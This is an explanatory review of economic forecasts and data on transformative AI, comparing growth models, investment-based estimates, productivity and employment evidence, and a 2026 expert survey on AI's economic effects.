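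*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same multiplication but adds investment, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. Anthropic benefits if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues write that their views are not necessarily the company's, and that they used its model Claude as a research and writing assistant. Some of their inputs come from records of how people use Claude. But they publish their equations and parameters, so skeptics can rerun the model with other values.

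In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, and people perform each task many times. A task might be reviewing contracts, and a person can do each review alone or with AI, or AI can do it alone. The elasticity of substitution between these pieces of work is 0.5, so the work that AI doesn't do limits total output. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and a switch such as from software engineer to electrician takes time.

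The three scenarios differ in how far AI spreads by 2030 and how disruptive it is:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
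| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI does 4 percent of all work in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, in which AI does 4.6 percent of all work, except that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over a decade. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity rises by 13.4 percent. GDP rises by more because the higher return on capital attracts investment, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. (The institute's survey of American adults implies an outcome near the middle scenario.)

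Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could do 14 percent of work in mid-2026 and was used for 10 percent of that, so it did about 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario requires this share to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

In that scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which equals about 60 percent of the original economy. Owners of capital receive nearly all the gain, and their income rises by 81 percent. Among workers, income shifts from cognitive jobs to all others. An electrician earns a third more than without AI, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. To keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to them, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare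 combined.

The electrician's raise depends on leaving rapid progress in robotics out of the scenarios. That omission is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If robots could also do physical work, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and the people already doing physical work would have less bargaining power.

Korinek and colleagues point out that the model also can't produce a singularity. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI speeds it up mainly by making the economy richer. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 as a result. The model lacks the feedback loops behind the 13 percent research threshold in another paper Korinek co-wrote, so it probably understates the research effects. Any gains from AI improving itself can enter the model only through the assumed cost savings.

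For the same reason, the 15 percent growth rate is not permanent. The reach and use of AI follow S-shaped curves, and in the extreme scenario 2030 falls on a steep part of them. Growth would slow again as AI came close to doing all cognitive work, unless the savings kept growing quickly.

### Changing one assumption

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what its owners can charge for its use. They chose this number by judgment, and it has nothing to do with what AI can do. They reran the extreme scenario with other values and left everything else as it was:

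| Increase in capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% |

Machines take over the same tasks in every row, but the gain in GDP doubles from the first row to the last, and the average wage falls in the first row and rises a lot in the last. When investors are slow to build more machines, the owners of existing ones can charge high prices, which leaves less for wages. Herbert Simon's argument that workers gain from automation relied on the assumption in the last row.

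The assumed speed at which pay adjusts also affects whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or unemployment. If their pay adjusts at once, it falls 42 percent below its level without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If it hardly adjusts, it ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Korinek and colleagues decide in advance how much work AI will do in 2030. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, instead describes a model in which this depends on investment. Investors pay for chips and for research into better chips and software, which together increase "effective compute", or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Above a certain level, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do a further fixed share of tasks, until it can do all of them. Automation then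 raises output, which pays for more investment.

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho also treat tasks as gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. They report that growth can still pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The formula for combining tasks helps explain why the weak links don't prevent this. At this elasticity, if AI labor is free and unlimited on 30 percent of tasks and the displaced workers all move to the rest, the economy's effective labor becomes about 2.5 times as large. The factor is nearly 6 if AI takes over 50 percent of tasks, and about 21 if it takes over 70 percent. Each of these gains is limited, but an economy that goes through them within a few years grows extremely fast. In the Anthropic Institute's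 extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of the work, but it cuts costs by only 55 percent, so the gain is much smaller.

With its default settings, GATE produces growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely". The figure is high partly because a single planner who knows the future makes all investment decisions for the benefit of a typical household. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho take this result as some evidence that the world invests too little. It may equally show that the model omits something investors know about, a possibility they acknowledge.

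Epoch AI also tested a more cautious version of the model, in which investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The model doesn't treat robotics separately, though robotics might slow automation, and it leaves out productivity growth outside AI. These omissions could push the result either way. The model includes a steep cost for expanding the chip supply quickly and a limit on total computation set by the heat that chips give off. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, but valued having a definite starting point for debate.

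### Growth inferred from investment

The five American companies that spend the most on AI infrastructure invested $381 billion in 2025, about one sixty-fifth of what GATE's planner would have spent. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI must be to justify the actual spending. They collected the figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts:

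| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also invest abroad and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices.

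Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned $620 billion worth. In the model, the amount of equipment they want is proportional to the AI sector's productivity. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of x. The companies then have to expand their equipment x times and replace what wears out in the meantime, which over four years costs

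620 × (1.75x − 0.75)

The spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives an x of about 2.7. The investment therefore breaks even only if AI-sector productivity rises 2.7-fold. The year 2027 accounts for 44 percent of the total, but no company has given formal guidance for it. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, x would be about 2.4.

The AI sector starts at about 3 percent of the economy, so one such boom adds only 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent. A second boom brings the total gain to 20 percent of GDP. They call the case with all three booms the "singularity", though growth stays finite in it.

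Wachter and Wachter put the gain in that case at 58 percent in the abstract, main results table and conclusion, but at "approximately 40" in the introduction. The 58 percent fits their other results, in which the AI sector grows from 3.1 to 38.7 percent of output while the rest of the economy stays the same size, but it assumes that companies have already built all the equipment they want. Elsewhere in the paper, companies close only a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want each year, and a rough calculation on that basis gives about 40 percent for 2030. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the difference, but the lower figure is probably the better one to quote for that year.

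The method shows what managers would have to believe if they were investing sensibly, but managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk to the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers wanted. Each of the five companies may also be building as if it will win the market, though they can't all win. If the expected boom doesn't materialize, they write, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

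### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both, and companies can make more agents by buying computers. Each agent is a perfect substitute for a worker and does the work of one to ten people. Sytsma assumes the agents are safe and the economy adjusts without disruption, so he regards the results as an upper bound.

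He ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045 with different parameter values. Growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. He notes that Agent World unsurprisingly grows faster in most runs, because the model is designed so that human population growth limits only Tool World.

In different parts of the report, Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. The average in the results table is 3.55, but a few runs with enormous growth pull it up. The median growth advantage is 2.6 percentage points a year, which over 20 years makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large.

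### Why the answers differ

| Study | Share of work AI does | Substitution | Research feedback | Physical limits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | Plays no part in the main estimate | None | None needed for so small a change | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues | 4%, 12% or 30% | 0.5 between tasks | Small, through a larger research budget | AI does no physical work, and capital expands slowly | 2030 |
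| *GATE* | Rises with computing power, up to 100% | About 0.6 between tasks | Better chips and AI software only | Caps on computation and efficiency | From 2025 through full automation |
| Wachter and Wachter | Not specified | AI output simply adds to other output | None, as booms arrive at random | None explicit | 2030, extended to 2050 |
| Sytsma | None independently in Tool World, potentially all in Agent World | AI agents replace workers perfectly | AI speeds up all technology | No explicit energy limit | 2045 |

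Growth is slower in Agent World than in GATE, even though AI replaces workers perfectly in Agent World, while in GATE low output in some tasks limits total output. The main reason is probably a difference in investment. Sytsma lets society spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of output on computers for AI, while GATE's planner begins by spending about 24 percent. In many of Sytsma's runs, AI agents could do any job but are too few to transform the economy by 2045.

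Acemoglu's estimate differs from Wachter and Wachter's because he adds up savings on tasks that AI could do in experiments, while they work from companies' investment, which reflects what the companies expect AI to do later. Even with no further booms, the investment figures imply a gain several times as large as his. Either AI will soon do much more than it did in those experiments, or the companies are wasting a great deal of money.

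### Where the probabilities come from

The spread of a thousand simulations depends on the ranges the modeler chose for the parameters, so it doesn't give the probability of real outcomes. Sytsma is unusually open about this and grades his parameters from "well-established" to "pure speculation". He calls the most important one, the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can run, "highly speculative" and varies it a thousandfold. His results therefore don't show that Agent World has even odds of growing by more than 4.6 percent a year.

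Wachter and Wachter's 25 percent probability for their singularity case follows from the 50 percent they assign to each boom. They chose 50 percent because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. If each boom had a probability of 20 percent, the singularity case would have a probability of 4 percent. The investment figures for 2024 to 2027 fit both choices equally well, because in the model that spending responds only to the first boom.

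Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and don't present them as predictions. They argue that the inputs are increasingly measurable, such as how many firms use AI, how much it saves per task, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. But their three scenarios differ by at most a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, so GDP figures up to now can't distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

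## What growth and employment data show

World output has never grown by anywhere near 20 percent in a year, so nobody can study explosive growth directly. But growth has sped up enormously since people began to farm, and researchers disagree about whether it sped up in jumps or smoothly.

### Jumps or a smooth curve

Robin Hanson believes in jumps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the human past into three eras with roughly steady growth in each. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth became some 250 times as fast with farming and another 60 times as fast with industry. If a third jump were in the same range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson writes "a week to a month", but his own numbers imply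 longer.)

Hanson also counts about nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, and suggests that the next jump may be overdue. This is weak evidence, because there have been only two jumps and he admits he knows no reason why eras should end after a similar number of doublings.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single smooth curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes the result. In the estimates, yearly growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took 6,400 years and the next about 500. A power law fits these figures well. On such a curve, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left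 until a certain date halves, and output becomes infinite on that date. In Roodman's fit, the date falls in 2047.

Growth has already fallen far behind this curve. The time left until 2047 halved between 1953 and 2000 and halved again by about 2023, so the growth rate should have doubled twice. Instead, world growth was fairly steady in the second half of the 20th century and is now about 3 percent a year. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

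The early figures are too poor to establish whether growth sped up in jumps or gradually. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians work from rough guesses about population and living standards. Hanson's doubling time for hunter-gatherers comes from just two numbers, about 10,000 ancestors two million years ago and 4 million people when farming began, and he assumes steady growth in between. Slow growth that gradually accelerated would fit the same two numbers. For the farming era, Hanson estimates steady growth of about 0.08 percent a year, while the growth rate in Roodman's data rises tenfold.

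Davidson, who later co-wrote the paper with the 13 percent automation threshold, puts more weight on why growth accelerated. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as they got richer, which broke this feedback loop, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI could replace workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI, and the loop would start again. Davidson's explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. But the historical record can't confirm that AI would restart the loop, because no earlier machine could replace people as completely as this AI would.

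### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in American data. He reasoned that if the economy were on the path his growth model describes, several quantities would already be moving in a particular direction. In the 2015 version of his study, Nordhaus ran one test on consumer spending and six on production:

| What should happen before a singularity | What happened in the United States | Result |
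|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on industries with fast productivity growth | Industries with rising relative prices gained share instead | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Total factor productivity grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight slowdown | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
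| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew 0.2% a year more slowly than output in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

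Nordhaus extended the trends from the two positive tests to see when they would reach 80 percent, roughly the capital share at which growth passes 20 percent a year in his model. Capital's share, starting from about 40 percent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, would take about 85 years to reach that level. He put the date at about 2100, give or take 20 years.

Information capital, meaning information-processing equipment and intellectual property, rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. If its share kept growing at that rate, it would reach 80 percent in roughly 140 years.

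Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion when he published the study in a journal in 2021. The 2021 indicators also covered how easily capital can replace labor, and productivity growth that the standard accounts miss.

People in the technology industry had objected that official statistics missed most of the gains from software and free online services, so Nordhaus tried to estimate how much was missing. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Even if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, measured total growth would be only 0.25 points too low. (The 2015 paper gives 0.025, apparently a slip.) He also valued the time people spend online for pleasure at $135 billion a year. His listed assumptions actually imply about $400 billion, but even that would add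 only about 0.1 points a year to growth between 1995 and 2015. These corrections weaken his argument slightly, but growth would still be far below 20 percent.

### Could the tests miss a sudden change?

Nordhaus expected the transition to "flash sufficient warning signals" for people to prepare. This holds in his model because he assumed that machines improve at a constant rate and replace labor with constant ease. But the trends he extended reflect the computers of 1960 to 2014, which could do only a small part of what people do.

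Hanson describes how the change could come suddenly. He imagines all tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on the highest ground, and machines as a rising sea. The many jobs that need roughly human-level thinking form a wide plateau. The water may climb the steep shore below it for decades without covering much land, but if it reaches the plateau's edge, a small further rise floods an enormous area. Economic data collected just before that point would look ordinary.

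Hanson estimated that if a new jump in growth were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Governments publish output figures quarterly and then revise them, so people might see only a few unusual figures before their lives changed.

In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter regards the tests as real evidence against a singularity soon and argues that periods of stagnation tend to persist. But the commenter also complains that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and made strong assumptions about the form technological change would take. Hanson similarly accepted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted Nordhaus's model, but he pointed out that other models of a singularity are possible and asked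 readers to find a simple one that fitted better.

The tests can therefore provide evidence against a gradual acceleration already under way, but not against a sudden one later. They would be more useful if they included measures of things that have to change early. Even a sudden advance in software needs chips and electricity, so a building boom would probably start before output rose sharply.

### Stanford's tracker

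In 2026 economists at Stanford revived Nordhaus's approach as the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 American indicators (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026). They kept three of his 2021 indicators, on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and dropped two that are hard to measure regularly. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. It might rise at first, if companies added machines before the machines raised output much, and fall later as each machine produced more and more.

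New indicators include interest rates, energy use and the "network-adjusted" capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that ends up paying for capital instead of labor, counted across the whole supply chain. For electronics, a share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no human help.

The tracker rates each indicator in four steps:

1. The researchers fit a straight-line trend, plus the usual fluctuations around it, to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019.
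2. They simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the indicator stays at its 2010 trend level and only fluctuates.
3. They compare the actual average over the past year with the simulated ones.
4. They call the evidence "strong" if the actual figure is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, "mild" from the 80th to the 95th, "contradictory" at or below the 20th, and "neutral" in between.

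On July 1, 2026, the tracker stood as follows:

| Strong evidence | Mild evidence | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Real interest rates | Output growth |
| Software and research as a share of private business capital | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Total factor productivity growth |
| | Software as a share of software and research | Labor productivity growth |
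| | Electricity generation | Network-adjusted capital share in electronics |
| | | Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry |
| | | Total energy use |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of a transformation. Two months earlier, three of its indicators were mild and seven were neutral.

Six of the twelve indicators are mild or strong, whereas chance alone would produce only two or three if nothing had changed since 2010. But the comparison with 2010 is very easy to pass for an indicator that was already rising. The researchers chose it because they count the persistence of an old trend as evidence. They describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. AI isn't needed to explain either one, since it hardly existed as a business tool before 2022.

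The mild indicators mostly reflect data center construction and software purchases, which one would expect both early in the scenario and in an investment bubble. The network-adjusted share in electronics, probably the best single test of whether machines are starting to reproduce without labor, is flat or slightly falling. All three measures of growth itself are neutral.

### Other reasons for a rising capital share

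Nordhaus and the Stanford researchers both count capital's rising share of income as a positive sign, but other things could also raise it. In the figures Nordhaus used, "capital" means all income except employees' pay, including mineral royalties, the income of self-employed people and the rental value of homes. If house rents rise faster than wages, capital's share of the whole economy goes up even without new machines. Nordhaus reports that some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors.

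His figures also include depreciation, the cost of replacing capital as it wears out. Companies replace software and computers much sooner than buildings, so a company that moves its spending from buildings to computers needs more income every year to replace its capital. This raises capital's measured share without making the owners richer. Capital's measured share also rises when companies gain market power and raise their prices.

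The share had been rising for two decades before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A much faster rise after that date, concentrated in the industries that use AI most, would be stronger evidence of AI's effect.

### The dispute over American productivity

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, said in February 2026 that the productivity gains from AI were finally visible (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He noted that the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing well. He calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He sees this as the upward part of a "J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganizing around a new technology before they profit from it.

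The job revision accounts for less of the rise in productivity than headlines suggested. It lowered the job count by about 400,000 out of roughly 159 million, or a quarter of 1 percent. Most of the rise was in the data before the revision, and its cause remains to be explained.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no such gains, and wrote in a note that month that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Philip Luck makes the skeptical case in detail in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He agrees that labor productivity growth has sped up, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. But output has grown at about its old pace, and productivity growth rose because hours of work grew more slowly.

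Luck thinks companies kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 while they waited for demand to recover, and have been shedding the excess since. The resulting productivity gain happens only once. In his data, the industries that held on to the most workers later cut hours the most. He also tried six measures of how exposed an industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the AI model Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours or raised productivity.

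He also cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. By that measure, total factor productivity grew 0.07 percent over the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent.

Luck's comparison between industries is good evidence that AI didn't cause the speed-up up to 2024, the last year with detailed figures. It doesn't cover 2025 and 2026, when AI agents became much more capable. His comparison with the 1990s is less convincing. He notes that output accelerated during the internet boom, whereas now hours are falling. That would be evidence against a technology that helps workers produce more, but if AI were replacing workers, hours would also fall at first while output held steady.

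Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. His lab rated labor productivity growth as neutral on its tracker in July, five months after his announcement. Even if he is right about the cause, growth of 2.7 percent is far from explosive and well within the range of ordinary booms.

### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates could give earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. Chow and colleagues set out this argument formally in 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses it to justify tracking the yield on ten-year government bonds that are protected against inflation. A rise in the productivity of capital should push rates up as well. (Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that rates would fall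 to zero, which is hard to reconcile with his own model, where each machine produces more every year.)

The size of the effect depends on how confident investors are that growth will accelerate. Suppose they were certain that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year for five years and then by 30 percent a year for the next five. Under the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, the ten-year real rate would be about 12 percentage points higher than if growth stayed at 2 percent. If they gave this future only a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth, the rate would be 0.7 points higher, because a safe bond is most valuable in the futures where people stay relatively poor.

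The Stanford researchers found real rates "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Investors as a whole are therefore not confident of explosive growth within ten years. They may think it quite possible or may never have considered it. Rates can't be used to tell which, since heavy government borrowing can also move them by as much as 0.7 points.

The argument also assumes that the people who buy bonds expect to share in the growth. Someone who expects to lose their wages to a machine has reason to save more, which would push rates down. Investors can also be wrong, in which case interest rates reflect their mistaken expectations and are no guide to future growth.

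### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of American firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers at these firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, then compared employment in those groups for workers of different ages.

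The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. More experienced workers have no comparable gap.

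Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The decline is largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and doesn't appear where they mainly use it as an aid. Base salaries have hardly diverged, though these exclude bonuses and shares.

Critics pushed back as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, as Fortune (2026) recounts. One rival explanation is that the rise in interest rates in 2022 hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors tested this and several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

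| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

With all three included, the gap is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to know whether to control for education. If college graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, then the smaller figure is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, then controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

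The timing also gives mixed evidence about AI's role. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reversed the pandemic boom. But the boom was over by then, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

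The gap also looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample has few small firms and too many people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference between the two estimates mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

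Even taken at face value, the effect is small relative to the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of those jobs are in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs come to slightly less than 1 percent of all employment in the sample.

### Studies that find little effect

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes other studies, which have reached mixed results. The Budget Lab at Yale compared occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. It found little relationship between exposure and total employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between the occupations found none. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found no effect on total employment. Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, found that employment had grown more in the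 sectors most exposed to AI.

These studies don't contradict the ADP results as much as they seem to. A gap that affects less than 1 percent of jobs would barely show up in total employment, and the monthly survey includes too few people to track 23-year-old programmers reliably.

Studies that compare firms give mixed evidence on whether AI is reducing young workers' employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same weakness among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, the firms that promote it should have cut back most on young workers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find this pattern in American résumés and job postings, where junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI and senior employment barely changed.

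Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which weakens both designs. A firm that has already stopped hiring juniors may then adopt AI to do the work they would have done. A firm that discourages AI may still have employees who use it, or may lose business to a competitor that uses AI.

Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in juniors' share of new hires in AI-exposed jobs to remote work, because the pattern disappeared once they controlled for how much of the work people could do from home. This is plausible, since new employees are harder to train remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP data, AI exposure still predicted the decline, so the disagreement seems to come from the data. Tucker found in government records that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared, though some of the decline may have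 begun earlier.

Job prospects have clearly worsened for young people entering exposed occupations. AI has probably contributed, especially since the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of remote work and disrupted education.

### Customer service and the wider scenario

Customer service is a good place to look for AI replacing workers, because chatbots can already answer many customers without a person. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that employment of young customer service workers and software developers has fallen substantially at the firms in its ADP sample. Employment of the youngest home health aides, whose work is much less exposed to AI, has grown.

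Growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the losses among workers aged 22 to 25, whose total employment was about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Farm workers likewise had other jobs to move to when tractors replaced their labor. If machines took over human economic roles in general, people who lost one job would struggle to find any other work, experienced workers would lose their jobs too, and layoffs would rise. In the ADP data, experienced workers are keeping their jobs, and both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022.

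Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that experience protects workers because AI is better at knowledge from textbooks than at knowledge gained through practice. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and the protection would last only as long as AI remains weaker at practical knowledge. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at both.

Employment is healthy today, but some of the most pessimistic models also predict this for the current stage of automation. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages collapse only after machines have taken over most tasks, and the Anthropic Institute estimates that AI still does a very small share of all work.

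## What economists, AI experts, forecasters and the public expect

The growth and jobs data so far fit both mild and extreme predictions, so people who must plan ahead often rely on expert opinion. The most detailed survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the American public for the survey. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually accurately, mostly in forecasting tournaments.

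The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished it, or about 3 percent. People willing to spend a whole day on it may think differently about AI from those who declined. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, calls the participants "leading economists" in its summary, but only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for experience and location, but the results changed little.

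### Three levels of AI progress

Participants read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but rarely solves hard research problems.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
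- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can do the full range of factory work.

An ability counted only if AI was about as cheap and reliable as a human professional, whether or not anyone used it. The researchers asked participants how likely each description was to be an expert panel's most common choice for the best match at the end of 2030. They also told participants how 361 experts had earlier expected such a panel to vote: 30 percent for slow, 48 percent for moderate and 22 percent for rapid progress. This may have pulled the answers toward those figures.

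The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts for the United States. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
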